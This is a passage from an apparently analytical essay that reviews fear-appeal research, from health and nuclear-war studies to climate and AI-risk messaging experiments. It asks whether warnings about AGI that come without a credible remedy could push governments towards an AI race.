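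The strong hypothesis predicts this pattern, but each figure rests on only 22 people. The margin of error around −0.60 is about 0.85 in either direction, so the backfire could be due to chance. The gap between the two figures is too large to dismiss as chance. Self and Rogers (1990) got a similar result for intentions to deal with a health threat, with effects of 0.64 when efficacy was high and −0.55 when it was low. They had 42 people in each comparison, and their evidence is also stronger for the gap than for the backfire.

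Smalec and Klingle did not leave out the remedy in their discouraging message. They told people that it would be hard to use. Other experiments in the same list described the remedy as unreliable, or simply did not mention whether it worked:

| Recommended response | What the low-efficacy message did | *d* with low efficacy | *d* with high efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking help for bulimia | Described it as difficult | −0.60 | 1.40 |
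| Using condoms | Pointed out that they can fail | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Examining one's breasts for cancer | Described it as difficult and less effective | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Getting a tetanus vaccination | Gave no efficacy message | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Taking exercise | Gave no efficacy message | 1.42 | 1.22 |

In these five experiments, frightening messages backfired when they cast doubt on the remedy and worked when they merely offered no reassurance. The exercise study, by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), fits the strong hypothesis especially poorly, because the threat had its largest effect on women who received no reassurance. One exception is the Namibian experiment on condoms, in which the stronger threat had an effect of −0.20 among students whom Tannenbaum and colleagues counted as having no efficacy message. In all the experiments they list with separate low-efficacy and high-efficacy groups,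 the low-efficacy results are split about evenly between positive and negative, while nearly all the high-efficacy results are positive.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tested whether messages that cast doubt on the remedy generally backfire. Unlike earlier reviewers, they separated these messages from those that didn't mention efficacy. The average effect was still positive, at 0.23, in the 17 comparisons where the message cast doubt on whether the response would work. It was 0.09, not clearly different from zero, in the ten where the message cast doubt on the audience's ability to carry out the response. The backfires in the table may therefore be chance results from a few small studies. Bigsby and Albarracín warn against firm conclusions because researchers seldom write such messages, probably because they think it unethical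 to discourage people from protecting themselves.

Warnings about AGI often reach governments along with doubts about the remedy. If one adviser tells the prime minister that AGI could escape human control, and another tells her that China would cheat on any treaty, she is more like the readers who learned that condoms can fail than like the smokers in the packet trial. The evidence about such readers is limited and mixed, but most examples of backfire come from them.

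Who gives the warning may matter as much as whether it comes with a remedy. Fukada (1975) tried to persuade women to get tested for syphilis. When efficacy was low, the more frightening message had an effect of −0.19 from a source with little credibility and 0.58 from a credible one. The prime minister's trust in her adviser might similarly make up for some of what the briefing lacks.

### Defensiveness without a backfire

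A warning can make some people defensive without turning the audience as a whole against its advice. If ten households throw the leaflet away in anger and fifteen buy flood boards, the average effect is still positive. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured only whether people moved towards or away from the recommended response, so their results do not show how many denied the danger or avoided thinking about it.

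An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), did examine such reactions. It found that strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses, and that strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages changed behaviour most. This supports the argument's first premise, that threatened people who see no remedy respond defensively, more directly than any result about average persuasion, but the support is not very precise. Bigsby and Albarracín point out that Witte and Allen counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either kind of reassurance, and did not use meta-analytic methods in their final test.

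Whether defensiveness amounts to backfire in the case of AGI warnings depends on who becomes defensive. A health campaign can succeed even if a tenth of its audience rejects it. Far fewer people make a government's decisions, and if the prime minister rejects the warning, persuading the average reader does not help much.

### Whether the remedy works, and whether people can use it

Bigsby and Albarracín also examined which kind of reassurance helps, combining 158 comparisons that covered 19,736 people and counting only intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.35 when they included an assurance that the recommended response works, and 0.18 when they did not mention whether it works. Assurances about self-efficacy, meaning people's ability to carry out the response, made no difference. The average effect was 0.29 with them and 0.31 without.

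Witte's model predicts that people need both self-efficacy and response efficacy, so the result for self-efficacy is surprising. One possible explanation is that the assurances were too weak to make people more confident. Another is that researchers have rarely tested the two separately. Of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín used, only Wurtele and Maddux's varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy.

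An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues (2014) suggests that self-efficacy does matter when a message actually raises people's confidence, rather than just tells them they can act. It covered attempts to make people take a risk more seriously, including some that were not fear appeals. Attempts that also strengthened people's belief that the response works had an effect of 0.38, compared with attempts that did not. For attempts that strengthened both this belief and people's belief that they could carry out the response, the effect was 0.98.

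Bigsby and Albarracín found a larger benefit from reassurance when they looked only at experiments that had varied both fear and efficacy. In 19 comparisons, a frightening message with positive efficacy information did better than an equally frightening one without it by 0.79 on average. Some of this gap probably arose because the messages without that information disparaged the remedy, but the gap is still much larger than the difference between 0.35 and 0.18. The evidence therefore supports including a remedy more strongly than it supports withholding a warning that lacks one.

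An adviser might reassure the prime minister that caps on computing power would work, but she might still doubt that rivals would keep to them. That doubt concerns collective efficacy, which none of these meta-analyses measured. Their result for self-efficacy is a poor substitute, because most people can get to a clinic without a rival's cooperation.

### Newer studies

Experiments since 2020 have not settled whether warnings without a remedy backfire. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles, most of them published after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and their intentions to get vaccinated. In the only study that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and detected no difference in the share who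 got vaccinated.

Researchers also have trouble changing the beliefs they want to study. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* (2022) describes an experiment in which about 370 people read articles that differed in threat and efficacy. The more threatening article did not strengthen intentions to take precautions, but it raised perceived threat by only about a tenth of the usual spread between people, and the high-efficacy article did not change people's belief that the precautions work. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people feel both very threatened and helpless. In the experiment reported in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), adding information about how to cope with a threat did not significantly strengthen intentions, perhaps because the sample was too small.

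### Applying the results to warnings about AGI

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, and messages on other subjects may work differently. Those about the environment or society had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a higher average for the environment and society, 0.24, but they included attitudes, and their estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be almost zero or nearly twice as large. If warnings about shared dangers have little effect in either direction, this research gives little support to the hope that they will rouse governments or the fear that they will backfire.

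In an experiment, Powell (1965) gave men messages about a threat to themselves, their families or the nation. None of the messages included an efficacy statement. The effects on attitudes were −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01, respectively. Each comparison had fewer than 30 men, so these figures are very rough, but they are a reason to doubt that results about personal danger apply to people responsible for a country.

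The participants also differed from government ministers. In the samples Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed, the average age was about 23, and two-thirds of participants were women, on whom fear appeals work somewhat better. Most participants had no staff to check the claims, no voters to answer to and no rival who would gain if they followed the advice.

The remedies were mostly things one person could do, such as wearing a seat belt or seeing a doctor. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended a repeated one (0.21). A government can sign an AGI treaty quickly, but the treaty protects people only if every party keeps obeying it for years.

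The fear was milder too. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the more frightening message raised it by one standard deviation. That is a large difference between two groups, but a student who has just read about gum disease can be much more afraid than her classmates and still be only mildly afraid. These experiments cannot show how a leader would react if she came to believe that everyone she knew might die within a few years.

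A smoker who rejects a warning usually just keeps smoking, so even a clear backfire in a health experiment would not show that people had taken up something comparable to racing to build AGI.

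## Warnings about dangers that only joint action can avert

A tetanus vaccination protects the person who gets it even if nobody else is vaccinated, whereas a treaty on AGI protects nobody if one country signs it and the others keep developing AGI. A prime minister considering such a treaty therefore has to judge whether other governments will act, as well as whether the treaty would work. Warnings about nuclear war and climate change have faced the same difficulty for decades, so they are a closer guide to warnings about AGI than warnings about tooth decay or smoking are.

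### What people have to believe about a joint remedy

Climate researchers study several efficacy beliefs besides collective efficacy, the belief that a joint response can succeed, because a voter can have different kinds of doubt about a climate policy. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* distinguishes response efficacy from *internal efficacy*, a person's confidence that she can take part in politics, and *external efficacy*, her confidence that the government responds to people like her. *Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?* also lists *participatory efficacy*, the belief that one's own contribution helps the group succeed. A woman may be sure that a carbon tax would work and that she could write to her member of parliament about it, but still not write because she thinks politicians throw such letters away.

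According to *What motivates people to defend science*, Hart and Feldman (2016) found that both self-efficacy and response efficacy made people more willing to sign petitions, contact officials and attend rallies about climate change.

A prime minister can propose a treaty to cap computing power on her own, but its success depends on rival states. Suppose she sees a 90% chance that the caps would keep AGI under control if every leading state obeyed them, a 50% chance that the rivals would sign, and a 60% chance that they would comply if they did. Her confidence in the treaty is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%. If an adviser convinces her that the caps are certain to work if obeyed, the figure rises only to 30%. It rises to about 40% if the adviser instead convinces her that inspectors would catch cheats, and she raises her estimate of compliance to 90%. The numbers are invented, but they show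 why reassurance about the remedy itself may do little for someone who mainly doubts the other side.

Belief in a joint remedy can also help to make it work, whereas a vaccine works equally well on people who doubt it. If neighbours each expect nobody else to help raise a river bank, they will all stay at home and it won't be raised. A warning that made every government more pessimistic about the others could therefore damage a treaty's prospects as well as people's opinion of it.

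Researchers often measure only part of people's beliefs about joint action. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* mentions calls to study beliefs about collective action, since slowing climate change takes cooperation from across society. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) asked 7,624 American adults how much good an action would do if many people took it. Someone could give the highest answer and still expect hardly anyone to take part. The equivalent question about AGI would show whether people think a treaty would work if states obeyed it, but not whether they think states would obey it.

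### Activists and survivalists

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of how people, mostly Americans, had reacted to the nuclear threat since 1945. Respondents to one survey, in Pittsburgh, put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. By the early 1980s about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Yet most people seldom worried about it, and they did nothing beyond telling pollsters what they wanted. Although people had little faith in their own influence, about 77% wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals together. Most opposed a freeze by the United States alone.

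Two small groups did act. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared them in 1983, and Fiske combined their results with those of other researchers:

| | Most people | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of nuclear war | Fairly low | Higher than most people think | Relatively high |
| Can citizens prevent it? | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Would they survive it? | No | No | Yes |
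| Worry | Seldom | More than most people | Little |
| Action | None | Writing to Congress, giving money | Building shelters, storing food |

This is the closest parallel among individuals to a state's choice between cooperation and self-help. Activists and survivalists both tended to think war likely, although a few studies found otherwise, so perceived threat doesn't explain why activists wrote to Congress while survivalists stored tinned food. They differed in which remedy they believed in. The activists thought that people working together could prevent a war but that nobody could survive one, and the survivalists thought the reverse.

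The survivalists don't fit the usual description of a defensive response, because they accepted the danger and prepared for it. If a shelter works, building one counts as danger control for its owner, though it does nothing for anyone else. A government that races to build AGI may also believe it is protecting itself. But a hurried AGI project puts other countries at risk too, while a shelter doesn't make war more likely for the neighbours, at least not directly.

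Tyler and McGraw compared people who were already activists or survivalists, so their results can't show that despair about preventing war leads people to prepare to survive it. The influence may run the other way, since people who have spent their savings on a shelter have a motive to believe that shelters work and that they will need one. Fiske thinks survivalists probably got their attitudes from their families, friends and the groups they identified with. Survivalists also felt they had little control over their lives in general, which may explain much of their pessimism about preventing war. To test whether despair is the cause, researchers would have to change the belief that war can be prevented in a randomly chosen group, then compare how many people in that group and in a control group build shelters.

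Even if people behave differently when they see no way to prevent a danger, they won't necessarily try to protect themselves individually. Preliminary surveys that Fiske describes identified a group of "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war quite possible and impossible to prevent, and concluded that they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. They reported little anxiety. Another group thought war very probable and took this as a reason to enjoy themselves now.

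### *The Day After*

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath. The film depicted the danger in detail but, as Fiske points out, did not address policy or whether political action was useful. It was therefore something like a nationwide warning without a remedy, and dozens of research teams studied its effects.

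People thought about nuclear war more for several weeks after the film. They became gloomier about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Both viewers and non-viewers reported more hopelessness, which suggests that the publicity mattered at least as much as the film. But several studies found no measurable change in people's views on arms control or defence spending. Nor did the film change how likely they thought a war was, or how much influence they felt they had.

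If a frightening message without a remedy pushes people towards self-help, the film should have raised support for defence spending, but it didn't. It didn't raise support for arms control either, so it also doesn't support the claim that fear rouses people to demand cooperation. One reason may be that support for a mutual freeze was already too high to rise much. Another is that opinions about defence come from long-standing loyalties and values, which one evening of television seldom changes.

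The film did lead some people to ring a free telephone line run by opponents of nuclear weapons, mostly for information, which is hard to describe as avoidance. In the French poll after Chernobyl, people living near reactors similarly wanted to know how the authorities would protect them.

Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* among films that changed public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They think it worked because its audience knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The studies in Fiske's review don't support the claim that the film changed public opinion.

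### Whether frightened people need more fear

Antinuclear activists were arguing at the time about whether to keep frightening people. Helen Caldicott, the paediatrician who revived the group Physicians for Social Responsibility, was famous for a speech describing what a single warhead would do to the place where her audience was sitting. Insiders called such speeches "bombing runs". In 1984 the group's director said that the time for such speeches had passed, which she had realised when a listener interrupted one to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

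In *Scared stiff* (1986), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued that most Americans had dealt with their terror of nuclear war by becoming numb, and that scaring them again would deepen the numbness. They advised activists to appeal to anger, love and hope, to offer newcomers an easy and public first step, such as signing a petition, and to describe a believable world without nuclear weapons. By their account, the campaign for a nuclear freeze drew in millions of people in 1982 because it offered credible hope. By 1985 there was still no freeze, many of these people could no longer believe in it, and some had gone back to doing nothing.

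Sandman and Valenti had little direct evidence of numbness, and they called their view of the speeches a wager. They acknowledged that recent reviews had found scarier messages more persuasive, but replied that the people in those reviews had not already been very afraid. That is a fair point, and it applies to most experiments since. But their diagnosis is hard to refute, because a person who reports little fear counts as numb.

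Fiske had a simpler explanation for the same calm. Ordinary people got on with their lives because they didn't believe their activism would change anything, and they might well have been right. She warned researchers who worried about nuclear war not to assume that everyone else was secretly as frightened. This disagreement matters for the argument about AGI, whose first premise is true only if people are defending themselves against fear. If Fiske is right, people who feel powerless to avert a danger can ignore it without being secretly afraid. Her practical advice was still similar to Sandman and Valenti's. She recommended pairing frightening messages with actions that people think would work and feel able to take.

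*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, describes an experiment in which participants received messages meant to frighten them, to make them feel more capable of having an effect, or to inform them about the arms race. Fear made women more active on the issue and men less active, though one experiment is not enough to establish a difference between the sexes. The thesis also found that people who felt more control over politics were more likely to have watched the film *The Day After*. Those who felt powerless, whom the argument is about, may therefore have been the least likely to see the warning.

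### Alarming messages about climate change

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One message described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style, and its effects depended on what the researchers measured.

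The climate warning raised people's willingness to share information about climate change on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message. But it reduced support for climate policy among people who started out with little or moderate belief in climate change. It also reduced the number of trees people earned by completing pages of a dull number-sorting task, for which the researchers paid to plant real trees. Three other interventions reduced tree planting too, and these four took the longest to complete, so fatigue may explain some of the drop. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that people who had just read about an enormous danger may have felt that planting a few trees was futile.

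The fall in policy support among doubters is a real backfire, but it doesn't fit Witte's model very well, because under that model people who see little threat should ignore a warning. The doubters moved away from the warning's advice, perhaps because they thought someone was exaggerating to manipulate them. A government that regards AGI as science fiction could react to a lurid warning in the same way, more from disbelief than from helplessness.

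Another of the 11 messages described collective action that had worked. It raised support for climate policy among people with moderate or strong belief in climate change, and it strengthened belief in climate change even among sceptics. This is close to testing whether a doubter takes a flood forecast more seriously after being shown that flood boards work. But messages that did not focus on remedies, such as one that made climate change feel closer to home, also strengthened sceptics' belief, so relief from helplessness may not explain the effect.

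Collective efficacy did well again in an experiment with 31,324 Americans. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) compared 17 messages meant to get people to campaign on climate change. The most consistently effective message gave examples of successful campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and bring them closer to others. It increased campaigning by up to 10 percentage points. Danielle Goldwert summed up the message as "collective action has worked in the past, it can work again" in The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Messages that relied on guilt or anger did less well on average, according to Stanford University (2026), which counts against Sandman and Valenti's confidence in anger.

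The winning message combined efficacy with the promise of feeling good, and Goldwert and colleagues can't tell which of the two made it effective. Its main example was the Sunrise Movement's campaign for a US climate law. The example showed American readers that citizens can influence their own government, but it didn't require them to believe that China would cut its emissions too.

### Experiments on AI warnings

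The experiment closest to the argument about AGI comes from the Oxford master's dissertation of Johanna, who described it on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth read none. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

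The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk to humanity's existence as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two articles did. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant.

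These results count against the claim that a warning without a remedy is worse than silence. People who read only about the dangers became more willing to support both regulating AI and pausing it. The results also give some support to the weaker claim that a remedy helps. Readers of the hope article thought regulation would be more effective, which partly explained their support for it, and they found the article more credible than the fear article. But people who felt more hopeful were less inclined to support a pause, so reassurance can also lead people to think drastic measures are unnecessary.

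Johanna asked readers to treat the findings with caution because she had tested many things without firm hypotheses. Also, only one article represented each emotion, and the articles may have differed in other ways. The remedies were American, so a reader could support them without thinking about any other country.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used much shorter messages and a much larger sample. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines on one of three topics: AI's threats to humanity's existence, harms it already causes, or its benefits. A control group saw none. The headlines about existential threats made people think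 AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, the existential headlines seemed to lower people's ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the larger third experiment did not replicate this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results offer little evidence about what institutions choose to fund or regulate.

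The finding that the headlines raised perceived threat is useful for the argument about AGI. If most readers had reacted by denying the danger, average perceived threat would have stayed the same or fallen. A minority may still have denied it.

Greater exposure to warnings had a larger effect in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed attendees before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while a fifth of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

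Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that most people would dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it reminds them of death. The newcomers at Harvard didn't dismiss it. But they had chosen to attend, and people who can't bear to think about extinction probably stayed away. There was also no comparison group, and 93% of all the respondents already thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

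### Messages about the race itself

None of those experiments measured whether a warning makes people want their country to race. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), a survey experiment from GovAI, a research group then at Oxford. The participants, all Americans, read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, and some then read a short news article. In one version, a security official urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

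Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of worsening the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even at the cost of some of its advantages. Only the Musk version made much difference. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27% and made readers more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives. Across the whole sample, answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military AI.

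So a warning turned people against racing when it described the race as the danger. The effect is fragile, since the Hawking version described the same danger and had little effect. Neither article mentioned losing control of an AGI. Attitudes may also have changed since 2019, when AI was far weaker and few people had used it. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that fear of an AI catastrophe makes the public more eager for an arms race.

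An earlier experiment had a similar result. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* that Americans who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than those who read about it as social progress. Alarming descriptions seem to reduce public support for building AI, at least compared with flattering ones.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One explanation is that fear of AI makes people want their own side to have it. The paper raises another possibility, that people who call AI risky simply mean that it is important. This would fit Landau-Taylor's view that warnings make governments want AI by convincing them of its power. But the survey shows only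 that the two attitudes are correlated, and a person can support AI for logistics or intelligence analysis without wanting a race to AGI.

### The case for concrete harms

Some campaigners think extinction is a poor subject for warnings. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

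Trippenbach and colleagues offer two explanations besides the dread of death. People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so a rapid advance to superintelligence seems unrealistic. They also find it hard to care about a danger with no connection to their own lives. A parent can imagine losing a child who has become attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Hoes and Gilardi's results partly fit this, since people in all their groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

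The ranking can't show that messages about extinction repel people. Participants had to choose the worst of every four messages, so some message would come last even if all 18 made people more willing to act. The study had no control group that saw no message. People also reported what they thought would move them, which may differ from what does. Johanna and Hoes and Gilardi used control groups, and in both cases warnings of catastrophe led people to take the danger more seriously. These results are compatible with the ranking, because a warning about extinction can be better than no warning and worse than a warning about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues say that they have no direct evidence that the fear of death works this way for AI.

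Their case for focusing on concrete harms doesn't depend on extinction messages backfiring. They think public anger about, say, suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that regulation could stop at age limits for chatbots. People in their focus groups who feared for their jobs seldom saw this as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain, which may be another obstacle.

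This approach has an advantage for anyone worried about an AI race, because a government warned that chatbots harm children has no obvious reason to build a more powerful one before China does. But the resulting laws would mostly bind domestic companies. The prime minister would learn nothing about a data centre in a rival country from an audit in California, so she would still have to decide whether to trust an agreement between states.

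### Belief that an agreement can work

The second premise of the argument is that warnings about AGI raise perceived threat more than they raise belief in cooperation. The experiments provide fairly good evidence that the warnings raise perceived threat, but none of them measured whether a warning changes people's belief that an international agreement on AI could work.

Surveys tend to ask what people want. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts who should be responsible for managing the risks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems, even if it had to give up some sovereignty. A person can strongly favour cooperation and still expect it to fail, as many supporters of climate treaties do.

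| Source | Closest question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna | How effective would AI regulation be? | Whether other countries would restrain themselves |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Do you support AI governance and policies? | Whether they would work |
| *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* | Should companies, governments or international institutions manage the risk? | Whether any of them would succeed |
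| *Governing Artificial Intelligence* | Should your country work with others? | Whether the others would do their part |
| GovAI | How likely is it that the US and China can cooperate on this AI issue? | Whether a warning changes the answer |

The closest survey question comes from GovAI, which asked Americans how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI. They put the chance at 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy, and at 48% for making AI safe and consistent with human values. These are averages from several years ago, and cooperation on safety could mean much less than a treaty with inspectors. But they suggest that the public was unsure about cooperation and had not given up on it, so a warning could move people either way.

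Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by giving one group a warning about AGI, a second the same warning with a plan for a verified agreement, and a third nothing. They would ask everyone before and afterwards how likely rival states were to sign and obey such an agreement, and then whether their own country should slow down or try to get ahead. If people who read only the warning became less confident that rivals would sign and comply, and more supportive of trying to get ahead, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument from people who had heard a warning about AGI.

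## Whether governments react to threats as people do

The argument's third premise is that governments react to threats enough like people for the same pattern to hold. The people in these experiments answered only for themselves, whereas a prime minister who hears a warning about AGI has to persuade a cabinet, rely on ministries to carry out its decisions, and give the public reasons for them. Separate bodies of research on frightened leaders, organisations under threat and the way politicians argue about danger support the premise to different degrees.

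### Leaders who see no good option

Irving Janis, who had recorded the lectures on tooth decay, later studied how people make hard decisions. In the theory he published with Leon Mann in 1977, a person's reaction to a warning depends on what she believes about her options and her time:

| What she believes | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|
| Carrying on as before is safe | She carries on. |
| Carrying on is risky, but the obvious alternative is safe | She switches to it without much thought. |
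| Both are risky, and there is no hope of finding anything better | Defensive avoidance. |
| Both are risky, and there is no time to look for anything better | Panic. She grabs the first plan that promises relief. |
| Both are risky, but there is hope of something better and time to look | She searches carefully and weighs what she finds. |

A prime minister may think that carrying on will let somebody build an unsafe AGI, and that slowing down alone will let a rival get ahead. If she also thinks a treaty is out of reach, the theory predicts defensive avoidance. She puts off the decision if she can, or hands it to someone else, perhaps a commission, if there is a deadline. If she has to decide herself, she picks the least bad option, persuades herself that it is better than it is, and avoids anyone who might point out its faults. Janis and Mann called this last response *bolstering*.

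Bolstering could link fear to racing, which Witte's model does not do. A prime minister who has reluctantly decided to race might tell herself that engineers will work out how to control AGI in time. But the theory does not predict that she will choose to race. She could just as easily bolster a weak treaty or a policy of doing nothing.

An adviser can also meet the conditions of Janis and Mann's theory more easily than those of Witte's, because frightened decision-makers need only some hope of finding a good remedy rather than confidence in a particular one. An adviser with no treaty to propose might provide this hope by explaining who is working on inspection methods and when they expect results. Insisting that AGI is a year away could destroy it, since people who think they have no time to search for a remedy tend to panic.

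The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow applied these ideas to international crises in *Between Peace and War* (1981). One of his main cases is Germany in July 1914. German leaders backed Austria against Serbia, believing that Britain would stay out of a war. Their ambassador in London repeatedly reported that Britain might fight, but they dismissed his reports. In Lebow's reading, they had committed themselves to a policy they saw no acceptable way to abandon, so they could not bring themselves to believe him. When the British foreign secretary made the danger plain on 29 July, the German chancellor hurriedly tried to restrain Austria, but it was too late.

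The leaders Lebow studied often picked quarrels because they felt weak at home or feared that the balance of power was shifting against them. A government that believes it is losing an AI race might likewise take a gamble and then refuse to hear how risky it is. However, documents rarely show whether a leader ignored a report because it distressed him or because he thought it was wrong. Officials in Berlin, for example, considered their ambassador too fond of the English, which is an ordinary reason to discount his reports. In a later book, Lebow extended this research into an approach to managing conflict that combines deterrence with reassurance and diplomacy.

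Direct tests are scarce. *Coping with serious threat*, a study from Yale, was designed to test Janis and Mann's theory by applying it to the nuclear arms race. Participants watched a film that made nuclear war vivid, and half then received a message meant to give them hope of averting it. The message did not make them measurably more hopeful, so the experiment could not show the effect of hope.

Leaders may also be less likely to feel helpless than the people in such experiments. An elected leader is probably more confident than most people that she can change things, and she commands a budget, an army and a diplomatic service. She might therefore keep looking for a remedy after most people would have given up, though some of the options available to her endanger other countries.

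### Organisations that tighten up

A cabinet could react defensively even if none of its members were very frightened. According to Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, people, groups and organisations tend to fall back on the responses they know best when their vital interests are threatened. Organisations do this because they take in less information, through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer, more senior people.

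A prime minister worried about leaks, for example, might discuss AGI with only six colleagues, stop consulting outside scientists and let her national security staff run the meetings. The government's response then depends on who is still involved. A defence ministry usually responds to a dangerous foreign technology by building its own. A foreign ministry might open talks, and a safety regulator might require tests. Threat rigidity would therefore lead to racing to build AGI mainly where the people left to decide are used to competing.

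The second half of the theory fits the argument about AGI less well, because it links closing ranks to confidence, whereas in the argument about AGI despair makes governments defensive. Staw and colleagues expect a group to close ranks when it blames an outsider for the threat and believes it can win. When the group blames its own failings or expects to lose, they expect cohesion to fall, leaders to lose influence and members to dissent.

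On this theory, the cabinet's response therefore depends partly on whom the warning blames. If the adviser warns that China may build a dangerous AGI first, the cabinet should unite, because he is describing an outside threat that the government may think it can beat. A warning that nobody can control AGI, including the country's own companies, should divide the cabinet, because part of the fault then lies at home and winning the race would not remove the danger. Neither effect depends on whether he proposes a treaty.

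Rigidity may help an organisation when conditions change gradually, because it leads the organisation to repeat what worked before. It does harm when conditions change so much that old lessons no longer apply, as would happen if the warnings about AGI are right.

Staw and colleagues relied entirely on existing research. Most of their evidence about individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s, and the studies of people, groups and organisations used differing definitions of "threat". They acknowledged that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. More than four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that the theory had become popular among management researchers without developing much. Researchers had often strayed from its core arguments and had yet to establish which threats make organisations rigid, and under what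 conditions. Threat rigidity is a plausible account of how a ministry might behave, but the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence about fear appeals.

### Whose survival is at stake

Scholars of international relations have also studied *securitisation*, in which politicians present an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued so that an audience accepts measures it would normally refuse. For example, a minister can treat a drought as a matter for the farming budget, or she can declare that the nation's survival depends on its water and send soldiers to guard the reservoirs. She can respond to the same drought in either way, and she need not be frightened to do so.

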